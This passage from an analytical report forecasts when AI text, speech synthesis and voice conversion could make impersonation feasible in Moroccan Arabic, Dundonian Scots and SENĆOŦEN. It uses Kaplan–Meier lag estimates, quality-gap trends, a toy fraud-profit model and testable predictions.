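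| Variety | First known test | Months after VALL-E | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan Arabic | January 2026 | 36 | Habibi, rated by native speakers |
| Algerian Arabic | January 2026 | 36 | Habibi, rated by native speakers |
| Iraqi Arabic | January 2026 | 36 | Habibi, rated by native speakers |
| Igbo | April 2026 | 39 | OmniVoice, 7.4% (7.8%) |
| Maltese | April 2026 | 39 | OmniVoice, 3.7% (2.0%) |
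| Māori | April 2026 | 39 | OmniVoice, 2.0% (4.9%) |
| Sudanese Arabic | Not by December 2026 | 47+ | 4.2 hours in Habibi's training, no test |
| Tamazight | Not by December 2026 | 47+ | 1.2 hours in OmniVoice's training, no test |
| Dundonian Scots | Not by December 2026 | 47+ | Voice conversion only |
| SENĆOŦEN | Not by December 2026 | 47+ | Synthetic voices, but no cloning test |

"Not by December 2026" means that no such test has come to light, which is weaker than proof that none exists.

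Averaging the six finished cases gives a lag of 37.5 months and suggests that every barrier had gone by month 39. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers could observe them. Applied to languages, it gives the share S still waiting after t months:

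S(t) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over every month up to t in which a variety gained the capability

Here d is the number of varieties that gained it in that month, and n is the number that were still waiting just before.

- **Month 36:** 3 of 10 varieties gained it, so S = 1 − 3/10 = 70%.
- **Month 39:** 3 of the remaining 7 gained it, so S = 70% × (1 − 3/7) = 40%.
- **Month 47:** no more had gained it, so S is still 40%.

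Four of the ten varieties therefore kept this part of their protection for almost four years or longer. Their average wait is unknown because none of them has the capability yet. Even if all four gained it in December 2026, the average for all ten would be 41.3 months, nearly four months longer than the average for the varieties that already have it.

Here the final figure is four divided by ten, because observation of all four unfinished cases ends in the same month. The method is more useful when observation ends at different times. Suppose nobody had checked on SENĆOŦEN after March 2026, which is month 38. It would count as waiting in month 36 but drop out before month 39, when six varieties would remain. The estimate would then be 70% × (1 − 3/6) = 35%. Leaving SENĆOŦEN out from the start would give 33%, without using the information that it had waited at least 38 months.

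This sample is too small to support a precise forecast. If the ten varieties were independent, the 95% range around 40% would run from about 10% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because two releases account for all six finished cases. The ten varieties were also chosen to show different situations, not drawn at random from a full list of languages. A random sample would probably include many more unfinished cases, because OmniVoice covers fewer than a tenth of the world's 7,000 or so languages. On the other hand, earlier tests may exist for some varieties, which would make the true lags shorter.

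The estimated date also depends on how the event is defined. Zhu and colleagues point out that an older project, MMS, produced synthetic speech in more than 1,000 languages but could not clone voices. A forecaster who required only intelligible speech, in any voice, would find earlier dates for many languages. No version of the estimate can show whether a language that still lacks the capability will gain it next year or never.

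### Is the gap between languages closing?

Release dates do not show how fast quality is improving. For text, the round-trip translation test by Burkert and colleagues allows a rough comparison between model generations. Because every passage starts and ends in English, the comparison uses high-resource languages in place of English.

| | Models of May 2024 | Models of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in high-resource languages | 0.82 | 0.85 |
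| Average in low-resource languages | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Difference | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Meaning lost in low-resource languages, as a multiple of the loss in high-resource ones | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The gap shrank by almost a third in 25 months when measured as a difference, but by only an eighth when measured as the ratio in the last row. A straight line through the two differences reaches zero in early 2031. Low-resource languages have clearly improved, but how quickly they are catching up depends on the measure. The averages also cover different models at each date, so part of the change may reflect which models Burkert and colleagues chose.

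Extending the gap in a straight line is especially misleading when scores approach the top of the scale. Suppose three generations of a model score 97, 98 and 99 out of 100 in English, and 60, 80 and 90 in a small language. The gap goes from 37 points to 18, so a line through those two figures predicts −1 for the third generation, which would put the small language ahead of English. The actual gap is 9 points. English had almost no room to improve on this test, and the easiest errors in the small language disappeared first. The third generation still makes ten times as many errors in the small language as in English.

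Speech tests have already reached this limit. Across 102 languages, the recogniser got an average of 4.0% of letters wrong in OmniVoice's speech and 5.1% in real recordings. Zhu and colleagues think the model's performance has exceeded what current recognisers can measure, and do not conclude that it speaks better than people. Further progress towards sounding local would hardly show in these scores.

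Changing the speech recogniser can affect the measured error rate more than changing the model. OmniVoice's error rate in Cantonese was 17.7% with one recogniser and 2.3% with another. If a forecaster compared an old result from the first with a new result from the second, the comparison would seem to show a large improvement even if the model had not changed.

Progress in a single language may not be steady. Zhu and colleagues also tested an older ElevenLabs model, Multilingual v2. In Vietnamese, it had an error rate of 73%, against 1.4% for OmniVoice, presumably because ElevenLabs had not yet added the language. In Turkish and Polish, it made fewer errors than OmniVoice. Generated speech in a language can therefore go from useless to very good in one release, and scores from before that release would not have predicted the change.

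A forecast of misuse depends on when a variety passes the quality threshold, not on when the gap with English closes.

### When few speakers protect a language

A language with few speakers offers little to anyone who needs many victims. The profit from a mass fraud is roughly:

Profit = N × (s × g − c) − F

N is the number of people contacted, s the share who lose money and g the average amount they lose. The cost of contacting one person is c, and F is the fixed cost of preparing the tools for the variety. To see the effect of size, assume that one person in 10,000 loses $500, that each contact costs one cent and that F is $5,000. Each contact then brings in an average of four cents after the cost of making it.

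| Variety | People contacted | Income after contact costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan Arabic | 34 million | $1,360,000 | $1,355,000 |
| Dundonian Scots | 150,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| SENĆOŦEN | 181 | $7 | −$4,993 |

On these assumptions, a fraudster needs 125,000 people to break even. The Dundonian figure is a high estimate because it counts everyone in Dundee as a speaker.

It also leaves out the option of using standard English. Dundonians understand standard English, so a fraudster should count only the extra money that the dialect brings in. If a local voice raised the success rate by half because people trust it more, that would mean 7.5 more victims among 150,000 people and $3,750 more income, which is less than the cost of preparing the tools. Speakers of SENĆOŦEN can use English too, so for mass fraud their language adds cost and almost no income.

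This protection depends on the fraudster having to pay F, but someone else may pay it. OmniVoice's developers spread their costs over 646 languages and then released the model for free. A fraudster working in one of those languages no longer has to recover $5,000, and even $3,750 from Dundee would be worth pursuing if a free model produced good Dundonian. A release unrelated to fraud can therefore remove a small language's economic protection.

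A small number of speakers offers much less protection against deception aimed at a particular person or community. The deceiver may want to swing a close local election, win a family dispute or take revenge. The value of these goals does not grow with the number of speakers, and one success may be enough. A false recording of a respected elder could even do more harm in a small community, where one person can have more influence. But people there know each other's voices and can usually ask the elder in person.

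### Three forecasts

The table gives estimates of when AI could make it feasible to impersonate a particular local person in a short message or call. The ranges are judgements, and each should have about an 80% chance of containing the true date. If a range begins in the past, this kind of impersonation may already be feasible.

| Variety | Generated text | TTS | Voice conversion | Arrival date |
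|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan Arabic | 2025–2027 | 2026–2029 | 2023–2026 | 2023–2026 |
| Dundonian Scots | 2025–2029 | 2027–2031 | By 2025 | By 2025 |
| SENĆOŦEN | 2030 or later | 2027–2035 | 2026–2033 | 2026–2033 |

#### Moroccan Arabic

Moroccan Arabic is a large dialect with a high-resource relative, Modern Standard Arabic. People already have an incentive to misuse AI-generated content in it, so the arrival date depends on quality and access. Voice conversion probably became good enough first, between 2023 and 2026. The range starts in 2023 because that was the year of the faked recordings of Omar al-Bashir. It extends to 2026 because conversion systems vary and the poor sound of those recordings may have masked faults.

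Darija text has probably arrived as well, at least for short messages. In 2025, graders gave GPT-5's Darija high marks. The upper end of the range allows for a longer delay before an open-weight model writes Darija equally well, and for the possibility that Moroccans would judge the text more strictly than the graders did.

TTS is the least certain route. Habibi scored 3.46 for the accuracy of its Moroccan dialect, which may be enough for a few panicked words but probably not for a calm conversation with a relative. A better model could build on OmniVoice, which came out in April 2026. If adaptation takes 15 months, as it did from F5-TTS to Habibi, that model would arrive in July 2027, while the 36-month lag would put it in April 2029. The estimate should be earlier if clean recordings are available, and later if Moroccans turn out to reject the newest voices easily.

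Software that can hold a live call without a human speaker will probably arrive later, perhaps in 2028–2031, because it also has to understand rapid Darija over a noisy line. Before then, a fraudster could still deceive a family by using voice conversion.

#### Dundonian Scots

Based on Kirk's experiments, voice conversion in Dundonian arrived by 2025. The dialect has few speakers and little recorded speech, but this didn't delay voice conversion, because Dundonians supplied the words themselves.

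TTS has to produce the dialect from text. Someone could probably make an intelligible Dundonian voice quickly by starting from English recordings, as Do did for Frisian with Dutch recordings. Making one that passes as local in Dundee is harder, because a model trained mostly on standard English will tend to produce a general Scottish accent. OmniVoice lets users request an accent or dialect for a designed voice, but a model can only supply accents its developers have labelled, and a broad label such as "Scottish" would not separate Dundee from Glasgow.

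The estimated date is as late as 2031 mainly because there is little interest in Dundonian. A company gains few customers by adding it, and a fraudster can already use English. A university project or an enthusiast could bring the date forward by years.

The range for text is wide because the dialect has no standard written form and nobody seems to have tested models on it. A short message may need only two or three local words, so the threshold is probably low.

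#### SENĆOŦEN

SENĆOŦEN, the language of the W̱SÁNEĆ people of Vancouver Island, has no high-resource relative. *Supporting SENĆOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (Geng, Littell and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 fluent speakers and 165 semi-speakers as of 2022. The researchers still built a synthetic voice from about four hours of recordings of one person. After they removed silences and set aside a test set, only 1.7 hours remained for training. Software estimated the quality of the voice at 4.3 out of 5, but no listener rated it.

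Text is a greater obstacle. A single SENĆOŦEN word can express much of what English says in a sentence, and the order of its sounds can change with the grammar. *TQET* means "put it out" (a fire), while *TEQT* occurs in "I'm putting it out". In the test recordings, 57% of the words had not occurred in the training recordings. The most comprehensive dictionary has just over 30,000 words and example sentences, a tiny amount for training a language model. Data from other languages could add some effective data in the sense used by Longpre and colleagues, but it cannot supply SENĆOŦEN words missing from the training data. The estimate for text is therefore 2030 or later, with a real chance that it never becomes good enough for misuse.

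TTS still needs correct text and the ability to copy a chosen person's voice. Wang and colleagues' anonymised voices show that researchers can already separate the language from a particular speaker. *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025) describes similar work elsewhere in Canada on three more Indigenous languages, and credits their communities with making the project possible. Access may therefore depend on what each community decides to share. Geng and colleagues had permission to use the dictionary, and an outsider without such cooperation would have a much harder task.

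Voice conversion is likely to come first, since a speaker of the language can provide the words. The software may handle some SENĆOŦEN consonants badly because English has nothing like them, which is one reason the range runs to 2033. The other reason is that mass fraud makes no sense with fewer than 200 speakers, so the date depends on whether one speaker ever has a personal or political reason to imitate another.

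Most of the potential audience are semi-speakers and learners, who may not notice errors that a fluent speaker would hear at once. The quality threshold could therefore be lower than for Moroccan Arabic, even though there is far less training data.

### Questions that a test could settle

These ranges are useful only if later evidence can prove them wrong. Each question below has a test and a date, and the last column gives a judgement of how likely a yes answer is. The first three questions are void if nobody runs the test.

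| Question | Test | Deadline | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a free model score at least 4.0 for Moroccan dialect accuracy? | Ratings by ten or more native speakers, using texts from the 1,083 Moroccan clips in the Habibi benchmark | 31 December 2027 | 55% |
| Will Moroccans judge cloned Darija voices human at least nine-tenths as often as real ones? | The listening test of Lavan and colleagues, with Moroccan recordings and listeners | 30 June 2028 | 50% |
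| Will Scottish listeners fail to distinguish synthetic Dundonian from real speech better than chance? | Kirk's six phrases, with TTS in place of converted human speech | 31 December 2028 | 40% |
| Will a free model clone voices in SENĆOŦEN? | A published evaluation of the model in the language with the ISO code *str* | 31 December 2030 | 30% |
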